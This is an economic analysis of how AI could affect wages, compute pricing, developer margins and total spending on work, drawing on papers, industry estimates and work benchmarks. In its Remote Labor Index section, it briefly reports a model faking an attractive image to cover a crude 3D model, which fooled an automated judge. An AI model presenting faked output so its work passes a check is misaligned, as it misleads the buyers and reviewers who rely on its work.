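The proof assumes that compute and labour are the only scarce things. If the zone without AI also needs farmland, it must compete for it with data centres and solar farms that can pay more, and its workers may not be able to produce what they used to. Restrepo points out that wages and income from land together would still rise, but that doesn't help workers who own no land.

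He thinks AGI is unlikely to make workers as a whole much less valuable, partly because it would also expand the supply of energy and usable land. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), responding to the chapter in *Discussion*, object that AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as people. They also doubt the proof's assumption that workers earn the full value of what they add.

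### Wages below subsistence

Barnett builds his case on those other scarce inputs. He uses a standard formula for output:

output = technology × labour^a × capital^b × land^c

The production function's exponents add up to 1, and the wage is the extra output from one more worker. AGI that can do any job has the same effect as a huge increase in labour. If capital and land don't grow with it, each worker has less to work with and the wage falls.

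The size of the fall depends on what stays scarce. Suppose labour's exponent is 0.6, capital's 0.3 and land's 0.1, and the wage starts at $100,000:

| What AGI multiplies by ten | Wage afterwards |
|---|---|
| Labour only | $40,000 |
| Labour and capital | $79,000 |
| Labour, capital and land | $100,000 |

If labour alone keeps growing, the wage falls to $5,000 once labour has grown about 1,800-fold. If factories, roads and machines grow in step with labour, the wage doesn't fall that far until both have grown ten-trillion-fold. A 26% improvement in technology would cancel the effect on wages of each tenfold increase in labour and capital. On these numbers, the scarcity of land lowers wages very slowly, though it would lower them faster if land became harder to replace as it grew scarcer.

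Any crash in wages in the next few decades would therefore have to come mainly from physical capital failing to keep up with computing. Barnett thinks this is possible, because the world's supply of computing routinely doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be an enormous task. But he expects AGI to speed up construction and invention, and he thinks wages could well rise for many years after it arrives.

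His pessimism is mostly about the long run. Technology can't improve forever, since growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When improvement slows, land and energy become the limits, as farmland was before the Industrial Revolution, when population growth repeatedly pushed wages down to what people needed to survive.

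In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence because workers died, and the resulting shortage of labour pushed wages back up. AGI removes that floor, since the supply of labour no longer depends on people getting enough to eat. The new floor is the cost of the energy that runs the AI, which could be less than a person spends on food. Barnett guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence by 2045, and a two-in-three chance by 2125.

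Three months after publishing those odds, he co-founded Mechanize. If his forecast came true, the payroll that Mechanize counts as its market would collapse while AI did most of the work.

Barnett forecasts lower pay but is fairly optimistic about people's lives, because they could live on investments, public benefits or charity. He also lists reasons why pay might not fall: laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to let AI govern or manage.

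Barnett and Smith disagree mainly about whether AI and people need the same scarce things. A shortage of chips limits only AI and keeps human work valuable, but a shortage of land or electricity also hurts people, because data centres then compete with them for farmland and power as well as for work. A cap on the land and energy that data centres may use would turn a shared shortage into one that limits only AI.

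### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Restrepo and Barnett describe economies in which AI can do everything. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, estimates what happens to American wages by 2030 if AI does only part of the work in cognitive occupations, which the paper defines as office, sales, management and professional jobs. About 62% of workers hold these jobs.

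In the model, AI and people are perfect substitutes within an automated task, but tasks complement each other, so a firm that drafts contracts more cheaply still needs people to build the office. Capital, which includes the computers, grows only if its owners earn more from it. The three scenarios have no probabilities attached, and differ in how much work AI takes on, how much it saves and how often it works without a person. Except for the first row and labour's share, the figures compare 2030 with an economy without AI.

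| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Income from capital | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

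Total labour income barely changes in the extreme scenario, because the wage bill of the cognitive occupations falls by 31% while builders, drivers and care workers gain nearly the same amount. AI can't do these manual and care jobs in the model, which leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

Pay for cognitive work would fall much further if wages adjusted freely. The model assumes that employers are slow to cut pay, so much of the damage shows up as unemployment, which reaches 17.9% among cognitive workers. With fully flexible wages, that rate is only 2.6%, but the cognitive wage falls by 42%. In the extreme scenario, AI does the automated tasks for a little over half of what they used to cost, so a 42% fall brings the wage close to the price of AI.

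The supply of capital matters even more for the average wage. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in what it earns. If it grew by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9% lower than without AI instead of 10% higher. If capital were available without limit at its usual return, the average wage would be 30% higher. Workers do worst when capital is scarce and AI saves little on each task. In one such case, GDP is 7% higher but total labour income falls by the equivalent of 4.3% of GDP, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the economy's gain.

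In the extreme scenario, AI does about 27% of all paid work without human help. The paper's equations imply that buyers would spend about 12% of GDP on that work, or roughly a quarter of what payroll would have been without AI. At today's American payroll of $16.5 trillion, that is more than $4 trillion a year. Multiplying AI's share of the work by its price ratio gives only about 14% of payroll. The rest of the estimate comes from the larger economy and from buyers wanting more of the tasks that AI has made cheaper.

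That $4 trillion in the United States alone is close to the $5 trillion of worldwide revenue that Damodaran calculated AI businesses would need in ten years. But Korinek and colleagues assume competitive prices and treat all capital as a single good. The $4 trillion therefore covers everything used to do the automated work, including chips, buildings and electricity, and leaves no extra profit for a company that develops the models.

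## The case that scarce computing power will hold the price up

Sellers of AI have little reason to undercut one another while all their chips are busy, because none of them could serve the extra customers. Buyers compete for the existing capacity, and the price depends on what the work is worth to them. In the SemiAnalysis report *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) expect this to protect the leading developers' margins, because none of them has enough compute to serve the whole market.

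Suppose sellers together have enough compute to do the work of 200 people for a year, and four groups of buyers want it:

| Buyer | Workers' jobs it wants done | Most it would pay per job |
|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | 50 | $300,000 |
| Software companies | 100 | $120,000 |
| Insurers | 200 | $70,000 |
| Makers of short videos | 500 | $8,000 |

The trading firm and the software companies take 150 of the 200 places. The insurers bid against each other for the last 50, so if all buyers pay the same price, that price settles near $70,000 a place. If capacity doubles to 400, the sellers have to fill the last 50 places with video makers, and the price drops to about $8,000. The sellers' total revenue falls from $14 million to $3.2 million, even though they still can't meet all the demand.

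In August 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, quantified this position in a conversation titled *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*.

### What a megawatt earns

The industry measures compute by the electricity it draws, so revenue per megawatt shows how much a company earns from a given amount of computing. Dylan Patel said that compute rents for $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year, and that Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million for each megawatt that serves customers. Two years earlier, in 2024, Anthropic spent $1.94 on compute for every dollar of revenue, according to Tunguz's *Revenue per megawatt*.

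Several other figures are in circulation, and few of them are measurements:

| Per megawatt per year | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $10–15 million | Rent on long contracts | Dylan Patel's account of the market |
| $25–40 million | Rent SpaceX charges for compute at short notice | Signed deals |
| About $17 million | Anthropic's revenue spread over all its compute | Measured revenue, estimated capacity |
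| $30–40 million | Leading developers' revenue from compute that serves customers | Dylan Patel's estimate for August 2026 |
| Up to $50 million | Anthropic's revenue at its highest | Dylan Patel's estimate |
| $70–80 million | Leading developers' revenue at the end of 2027 | Projection |
| Over $100 million | Serving the newest models at list prices | Simulation |

The $17 million is based on Anthropic's own accounts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion, or $67.8 billion a year. Dylan Patel says Anthropic began 2026 with just under 2 gigawatts and will end it with more than 5. If it averaged 4 gigawatts over the third quarter, it earned about $17 million a year per megawatt. Patel estimates that developers use about 40% of their compute to serve customers and the rest for research and training.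 On that split, each megawatt serving customers earned about $42 million a year, so his estimates look reasonable.

Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through Amazon and other cloud companies as its own revenue, whereas OpenAI counted only 20% before 2026.

The simulation comes from Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, also published by SemiAnalysis. They modelled a leading developer's AI running on Nvidia's GB300 chips and estimated that, at list prices, its output would bring in more than $100 billion in revenue per gigawatt, against about $12 billion in rent. Developers earn less than that now, probably in large part because they also sell through subscriptions and negotiated discounts. Most of the figures in the table come from one firm,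 which sells its estimates to investors.

### A gigawatt as a million workers

Dwarkesh Patel supposed that AI could fully do a white-collar job, which he thinks it is still far from doing, and that a gigawatt could run about a million such workers. If each does work that would cost an employer $100,000, then

1,000,000 workers × $100,000 = $100 billion per gigawatt, or $100 million per megawatt

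Each AI worker uses a kilowatt. At a rent of $12 million per megawatt per year, its compute costs $12,000 a year, which leaves $88,000 of a $100,000 wage available to whoever has the pricing power. Anthropic's $50 million per megawatt would correspond to a price of $50,000 per AI worker, or 50% of the wage.

The price ratio changes completely with the number of workers a gigawatt can run, and nobody knows that number:

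| Workers' jobs done per gigawatt | Compute cost per job | Revenue per gigawatt if AI costs as much as the worker | Price per job if a gigawatt earns $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $120,000 | $10 billion | $1 million |
| 1 million | $12,000 | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| 20 million | $600 | $2 trillion | $5,000 |

In the top row, AI costs more than the person and nobody buys it. The bottom row follows from Dwarkesh Patel's projections. He expects the number of AI workers at a leading developer to grow tenfold a year, from about 10 million in 2026 to a billion in 2028, as the developer buys more compute and each AI worker needs less of it. If the developer then had 50 gigawatts, each gigawatt would run 20 million AI workers. It could earn $100 million per megawatt, which sounds like parity with human workers, while charging 5% of what a human worker costs. Revenue per megawatt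 is therefore a poor guide to the price ratio unless the amount of work per megawatt is also known.

In his July 2026 essay *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, Dwarkesh Patel applied the same reasoning to a single chip. He argued that if a human-level software engineer could run on one H100, an older Nvidia chip, the H100 should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times its rental price at the time. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, which is the lowest estimate for a human brain that Restrepo cites. The highest is a thousand times greater.

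At a million workers per gigawatt, 100 gigawatts would do the work of 100 million people. If customers paid as much for that work as they pay those people, it would bring in $10 trillion a year, a sixth of world payroll. This assumes that all 100 gigawatts serve customers. If developers used 60% of their compute for research and training, 100 gigawatts would bring in $4 trillion, and reaching $10 trillion would take 250 gigawatts. Dylan Patel expects the world to have a little over 200 by the end of 2028. He also expects developers to move compute from customers to research, which would make paid capacity scarcer still.

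The $10 trillion also assumes that wages don't fall. That sum is more than twice what American desk workers earn, so AI would have to replace well-paid staff in many countries. Dylan Patel said that a million new software engineers would lower the price of software engineers. Dwarkesh Patel isn't sure. He notes in his essay that economists generally don't find that skilled immigration lowers wages in the long run, though he allows that such a large and fast change might be different. In the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, pay for cognitive occupations falls by 42% when wages are flexible. If pay for this work fell that much, the $10 trillion would shrink to $5.8 trillion. In Restrepo's compute-limited transition, too, scarce compute earns as much as the workers it replaces, but their wage can fall during the transition.

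### Who gets the money

From 2023 to 2025, chip makers and other infrastructure suppliers earned nearly all the profit in AI, while developers sold their services at or below cost. Nishball and colleagues argue that agents able to complete long tasks reversed this in 2026. They estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on serving customers rose from 38% to more than 70% in a few months. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) puts the company's overall second-quarter gross margin at only about 44%.

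A developer's margin depends on the rent it pays for computing power. If it earns $50 million per megawatt, it keeps 75% before research and training costs when the rent is $12.5 million, and 20% when the rent is $40 million. A higher rent raises the developer's c in the capture-rate formula. If buyers already pay as much as the work is worth to them, the price stays the same and the extra rent goes from the developer to the owner of the data centre.

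SpaceX showed how far rents for computing power can rise. Google agreed to pay it $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, or roughly $100,000 a year per chip, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026) calculate in *Meta Compute* that SpaceX charges Anthropic three times as much per megawatt as other cloud companies do, and Google four times as much. A GB300 system costs about $37 million per megawatt to buy, so an annual rent of $40 million per megawatt pays for the machines within a year.

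Few companies can build first and then sell capacity that is ready at once, as SpaceX did. Most data-centre owners have to borrow to build, and lenders want a customer who has signed for several years. The customer therefore agrees the price before the building exists, when there is still time to look elsewhere. Ontiveros and colleagues think that only Oracle and Meta, among the other large owners, could copy SpaceX, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google have better long-term uses for their chips. Dylan Patel expects most compute to still rent for less than $20 million per megawatt at the end of 2027.

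Suppliers further up the chain have raised their prices at very different speeds. Memory prices rose sixfold in the year to May 2026, according to Nishball and colleagues, and memory makers now earn far more from AI than does TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips. TSMC has raised its prices slowly. Nvidia has barely raised its price per megawatt. Its new Rubin system costs $38.1 million per megawatt, compared with $37.4 million for the GB300, although it does more than twice as much computing with the same power. Nishball and colleagues think both companies are making a mistake by not raising prices more.

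Dylan Patel doesn't expect AI developers to keep their current margins. He argues that once SpaceX charges Anthropic more, Nvidia will want to charge SpaceX more, and the memory makers will want to charge Nvidia more. Each price rise reaches the next supplier after a delay, but over time more of the developers' margin goes to their suppliers.

This began to appear in Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculates that compute cost the company 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. Anthropic attributed $5.0 billion of its compute costs to short contracts, which it said cost significantly more than long ones for the same compute. SpaceX earned about $5.0 billion in the same quarter from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

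Dylan Patel thinks application companies, which build products on top of the models, have so far earned very little and that users keep most of the value. He says the trading firm Jane Street, one of Anthropic's biggest customers, and Meta, which uses AI to improve its advertising, both gain far more from AI than Anthropic earns in profit from them. He gave no figures, and Jane Street sponsors the podcast, but the claim is plausible even when compute is scarce. In the example with 200 places, the trading firm gets work worth $300,000 for $70,000 because it pays the same price as the insurers. To collect the other $230,000, sellers would have to charge it more than they charge the insurers.

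### Rents are rising and AI is getting cheaper

Rents for computing power were still high or rising in late 2026. Scott (2026) reported that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October. The older H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, and sellers advertised it at a median of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Renting one for a year at $2.74 an hour costs $24,000, about a tenth of what Dwarkesh Patel thinks it would be worth if it ran an AI that could do an engineer's work.

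Newer chips rent for much more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied price of $10.85 an hour for the B300 on 28 November. SemiAnalysis treats $3 an hour as about $12 million per megawatt, which puts the B300 at about $43 million per megawatt, more than SpaceX charged Google by Dylan Patel's estimate. Customers with contracts may pay a different price from the implied one. Old computer hardware normally loses value, but Nvidia told investors in November that customers were renewing multi-year contracts for chips of the H100's generation at twice the original price, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026).

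The same DoNews report adds that the cost of AI tokens had fallen nearly 60% since May. Both can be true because a chip now produces many more tokens. Nishball and colleagues measured one model on the same Nvidia chip and found that better software alone raised its output from about 1,000 to 14,000 tokens a second. They think Anthropic's margin rose when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 at a third of its predecessor's price.

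Scarcity has therefore kept chip prices high but hasn't stopped the price of a given piece of work from falling. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. That is only 3.5% of its revenue, but sellers who could charge what the work is worth would not need to give discounts while short of compute.

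Some of Anthropic's pricing fits the scarcity argument better. Nishball and colleagues point out that Anthropic charges six times the normal price for a faster version of Opus, and that its average price per token rose after it cut the price of Opus, because customers moved up from a cheaper model. It has also rationed compute without raising prices, by limiting its coding tool to subscriptions of $100 a month or more and blocking some outside software that used a lot of compute. Customers turned away by these limits might have paid more, so the posted price may understate what the compute is worth.

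Expensive compute also helps the best developers charge more than their rivals. Suppose a weaker model needs three hours on a chip to finish a job that a better model finishes in one. If the chip costs $2 an hour, the better model saves $4 of compute, and its developer can charge up to $4 extra. At $20 an hour, it can charge up to $40 extra. Dwarkesh Patel expects that customers paying so much for compute would think it wasteful to run anything but the best model. Open-weight models would then put less pressure on the leaders' prices. According to Dylan Patel, though, they help keep chip rents up, because selling access to one brings in more than the usual rent.

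### How long compute could stay scarce

Dylan Patel forecasts that the world will add about 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. New chips do three to five times as much computing per watt as the previous generation, so computing capacity grows faster than the number of gigawatts.

In his July essay, Dwarkesh Patel estimated that a leading developer's compute triples each year, while Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year. For both rates to continue, revenue per unit of compute has to rise about 3.3-fold a year. If a developer started with a gross margin of 80% and rent per unit of compute stayed the same, its compute spending would fall from 20% of revenue to 6% in a year, and its margin would rise to 94%. Patel finds that implausible and expects rents to rise.

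That forecast already looks too high. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second. At that rate, revenue would grow about 4.6-fold in a year, so revenue per unit of compute would need to rise only about 1.5-fold. Scarcity would ease sooner if growth slowed further. Anthropic added fewer dollars of revenue in the third quarter than in the second.

Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the threefold annual growth in compute comes from better chips (1.4-fold), new factories (1.2-fold) and AI companies taking production capacity away from phones and other devices (1.8-fold). He expects AI's share of TSMC's most advanced large-scale production line to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027, which would leave little more capacity to take. Better chips and new factories alone would increase compute by only about 1.7-fold a year.

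New chip factories depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Kandek (2026), in notes on an earlier interview with Dylan Patel, records that making a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 3.5 EUV machines a year. About 300 machines are in use, and ASML ships about 70 a year, which may rise to a little over 100 by 2030. By then, all the machines together could make at most about 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year, and they also have to make chips for other uses.

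The return on adding supply is very large. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that $6 billion spent on a chip factory lets it produce a gigawatt of compute every year. If each gigawatt earns $100 billion a year, then over five years the first earns for five years, the second for four, and so on, for a total of 15 gigawatt-years, or $1.5 trillion. Even if half of that goes to other companies in the supply chain, the return is more than a hundred times the original spending, so he asked why anyone would let a shortage of mirrors for EUV machines limit production.

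Dylan Patel answered that the signal takes years to reach the far end of the supply chain. Earlier in 2026, Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for EUV machines, didn't think it would need to make enough for 100 machines a year. It now plans to, but he thinks that is still too few. An EUV machine costs about $400 million, and he thinks anyone who could persuade ASML to sell them one should buy it and wait to resell it for more than $1 billion.

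Financing also limits the supply of computing power. SemiAnalysis forecasts $11 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure from 2024 to 2029, of which about $5 trillion would have to be borrowed. Lenders have been willing so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. But according to Cape Fear Advisors, about $214 billion of the compute Anthropic has since committed to buy comes from deals that include termination rights or depend on conditions such as the supplier securing financing. Elon Musk, who sells compute that is already running, wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies that depend on AI data centres.

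Politics could push the price of compute up or down. Dylan Patel cites bans, moratoriums and proposed charges on data centres in New York, Texas and Ohio, all of which would reduce supply. Ruppel (2026), in *Digital Power Digest*, also cites strain on the electricity grid and new rules in Pennsylvania. Limits on releasing models push the price down, because a developer that can't sell its best model earns less per megawatt and can't bid as much for compute. OpenAI was holding back its Astra model when the two Patels spoke, but has since released it.

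Dwarkesh Patel raises the best-known precedent against his own argument. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals would rise over the next decade, and lost. High prices led people to find more of the metals and ways to use less. Patel thinks compute is different because its supply responds much more slowly and it has fewer substitutes, but he accepts that it will eventually get cheap again. The shortage he describes lasts as long as compute only triples each year, which is a much weaker claim than saying AI will always be priced like a worker.

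The highest rents could end before the shortage does. Either side can end SpaceX's contracts with Google and Anthropic on 90 days' notice once the initial periods finish, between December 2026 and March 2027. Anthropic says it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available. By November, Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, with $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

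These commitments would be dangerous if the shortage ended early. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Anthropic would still owe for much of the compute. The companies that bought the most compute because of the shortage would then have idle chips and the strongest reason to start cutting prices.

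## How far AI replaces workers, and what cheaper work does to total spending

How much of that compute earns money depends on how much work employers can hand over to AI. AI usually takes over some of a job's tasks, and people keep the rest. AI sellers' revenue then depends on how much employers still spend on those people and how much more work they buy once it is cheaper.

### Tasks, jobs and payrolls

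Suppose an insurer employs ten claims handlers at $100,000 each. They spend 60% of their time on documents and letters, 30% deciding claims and 10% talking to claimants who are upset or confused. If AI takes over the documents and letters, the remaining work would keep four people busy. The insurer can cut six jobs if it can reorganise the department so that four people spend all their time on decisions and conversations. Otherwise, it pays for the AI and all ten handlers. To replace the whole payroll, AI would also have to decide claims and talk to claimants.

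Once AI also decides the claims, conversations with claimants limit how many can be settled. Buying more AI wouldn't raise that limit, but hiring one more person who is good with claimants would add as much capacity as ten extra handlers used to. An insurer with enough claims would pay that person far more than $100,000. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei described the same effect in May 2026. When AI automates 90% of a job, Amodei said, "the 10% kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", and people become about ten times as productive.

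But cheaper claims handling doesn't cause ten times as many accidents. If the number of claims stays the same, one person can handle all the conversations, and ten people compete for that job. Labor for the tasks left to people becomes scarce and well paid only if buyers want much more of the finished product or if few workers can do those tasks.

### How a falling price divides the budget

The elasticity of substitution, σ, turns this into numbers. Let r be the price ratio, p/w. When r falls by 1%, the employer uses about σ% more AI work for each unit of human work. If it would use equal amounts at r = 1, then at any other price it uses r^(−σ) units of AI work per unit of human work. Each unit of AI work costs r times as much as a unit of human work, so the employer spends r^(1−σ) on AI for every dollar it spends on people, and

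AI's share of spending = r^(1−σ) / (1 + r^(1−σ))

| AI's price relative to a person's (r) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 50% | 99% |

When AI costs a tenth as much as a person and σ is 0.5, the employer uses a little over three units of AI work for each unit of human work. AI then does 76% of the work, but its sellers collect only 24% of the spending, and every further price cut lowers that share. If the budget stays the same size, AI sellers as a group would earn more by charging more, but each can still gain by undercutting the others. When σ is 2, employers switch to AI much more readily, and nearly the whole budget goes to AI.

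Computers look more like the left-hand column, since American companies' spending on them has never passed about 4% of GDP, however cheap calculation became.

The formula assumes that half the payroll goes to tasks AI can do. If that fraction is a instead, AI's share becomes

a × r^(1−σ) / (a × r^(1−σ) + 1 − a)

With AI at a tenth of the human price and σ at 0.5, AI's share is 24% when a is 50%, 74% when a is 90% and 97% when a is 99%. Making AI another ten times cheaper while a stays at 50% would cut its share from 24% to 9%. When AI and people complement each other, sellers therefore gain much more by extending AI to new tasks than by making it cheaper at the old ones. Much of the disagreement about AI and jobs is about how fast a will rise.

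### When cheaper work means more spending

So far the budget has stayed the same size, but buyers may spend more or less when the price of the finished work falls. Suppose a translation agency charges $100 a document and sells 1,000 documents a year, for $100,000. If AI cuts the price to $10, total spending rises only if customers buy more than 10,000 documents a year. If they buy 5,000, they spend $50,000, although the agency translates five times as many documents as before.

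The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly the quantity bought responds to a change in price. When it is above 1, the quantity rises proportionally more than the price falls, so spending grows. Economists often call that case the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

The two elasticities work together. Take a payroll of $100, half of it for tasks that AI takes over at a tenth of the human price and half for tasks that people keep. If wages stay the same, the employer's customers end up paying for this much AI and human work:

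| | Demand elasticity 0.5 | Demand elasticity 1 | Demand elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | AI $16, people $50 | AI $24, people $76 | AI $55, people $175 |
| σ = 1 | AI $28, people $28 | AI $50, people $50 | AI $158, people $158 |
| σ = 2 | AI $39, people $4 | AI $91, people $9 | AI $500, people $50 |

Spending on people rises above the original $50 only when the demand elasticity is larger than σ, meaning that customers respond more strongly to a cheaper product than employers do to cheaper AI. For the same $100 payroll and AI price, AI's revenue ranges from $16 to $500, so estimating the market for AI by adding up wages can overstate it or greatly understate it.

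One industry can reach the right-hand column because its customers can spend less on other things, but the whole economy can't, since total spending grows only as fast as total income. When customers spend less on one industry's product and more on restaurant meals or home care, where people do most of the work, that money becomes wages. In the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, pay in manual and care jobs rises by a third, partly because AI makes everything else more plentiful.

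Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality*, model a 1% fall in the price of imported AI for a Latin American economy where about half of all workers have informal jobs, without legal protections. When AI and formal workers complement each other, cheaper AI raises formal employment, wages and investment. When they are substitutes, it reduces demand for formal workers, and more of them move into informal jobs. The model can't be used to determine which case holds in reality, because the researchers choose σ, which measures how easily AI can replace formal workers, before they run it.

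Some evidence that AI complements workers comes from a study of customer-service staff, in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average and helped the least experienced most. But an employer with a fixed number of calls to answer could use the same gain to manage with 13% fewer staff, and could hire fewer beginners even though the tool helps them most.

There is little evidence on whether demand is growing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Growing demand could explain this, but clients may also mention AI more often in projects that would have been large anyway. The finding also doesn't show whether clients spend more on freelancers in total, and an earlier study of American firms found that heavy users of freelancers spent less on them as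 they bought AI.

### What AI can do at work

The size of a today depends on how much paid work AI can finish to a buyer's satisfaction. The most direct test of this is the Remote Labor Index, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI. It uses 240 projects that freelancers completed on Upwork, including 3D models, architectural plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, or about $22 an hour. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and three trained reviewers decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

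When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3%, about twice the 20.8% scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Hinchcliffe (2026) notes in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that the score has doubled roughly every three months. That pace can't last long, because one more doubling would bring the score to 83%.

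The index leaves out remote projects that need direct contact with the client, such as tutoring and customer service, and those that take a long time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking. In the insurer's department, it would cover the documents but not the conversations. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that AI could replace 41.3% of freelancers, let alone of all workers.

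A buyer also can't always tell which projects AI has done well. The index's automated judge was tuned on older models and then tested on two newer ones. It passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human reviewers passed 6.25%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and somebody had to open its 3D model to find that it was crude and badly shaped. Until machines can check work reliably, the buyer has to pay a person to do it.

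Failed projects cost money too. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If it had always spent that much, 100 projects would have cost $15,000 and produced about 16 acceptable results. That is roughly $950 per acceptable result, more than the average freelancer charged. At Fable 5.2's success rate and the same limit, an acceptable result would cost about $360. These are upper bounds because the agents often spend less than the limit, but AI quickly becomes worth buying as it fails less often.

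AI does much better on OpenAI's GDPval, which has 1,320 tasks, mostly desk work, from 44 well-paid occupations. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human professional. By early 2026, experts rated the best model's work as good as the professional's or better in about 74% of comparisons. At the time, almost no agent could pass more than 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

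Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on AI and the economy, attributes the difference to the content and context of the tasks. GDPval tasks mainly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which AI does well. Remote Labor Index projects often require several files in specialised formats that must be consistent with one another. In the first round of tests, about 36% of the failed projects were incomplete and 15% were inconsistent, for example because a house's design changed between two drawings.

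Small failure rates also compound over longer projects. If errors are independent and AI gets each step of a ten-step project right 90% of the time, it gets the whole project right only 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it gets the whole project right 90% of the time. A modest improvement in each step can therefore turn AI from a helper that needs constant checking into a replacement for the worker, and tests of whole projects may show little progress for years and then a sudden jump.

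The leading models now perform almost equally well on GDPval tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* gives Claude Opus 5.5 a chess-style Elo rating of 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full 1857 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 1856. On the usual Elo scale, a ten-point lead means judges would prefer the higher-rated model's work about 51% of the time. Buyers can therefore choose among several sellers for this kind of desk work, which supports the case for a competitive price.

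Epoch AI also tested AI on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the available marks on average. In November, Epoch tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

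Earning two-thirds of the marks on a task is very different from finishing two-thirds of the tasks. If a colleague has to fix a third of every report, Epoch AI can save some of its staff's time but can't leave a job unfilled. Still, these models were far better than those of February, when an Epoch AI researcher tried to automate his own job and AI failed every task.

The remaining gaps also follow no obvious pattern. On the Remote Labor Index, models do about as well on projects that took people a long time as on short ones. They finish some digital art and programming projects in minutes but fail to transcribe a piece of music or test a fast-moving game. Employers can't assume that AI will take the quick, simple tasks first, so it's hard to know which skills will be the bottleneck.

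### What has happened to employment

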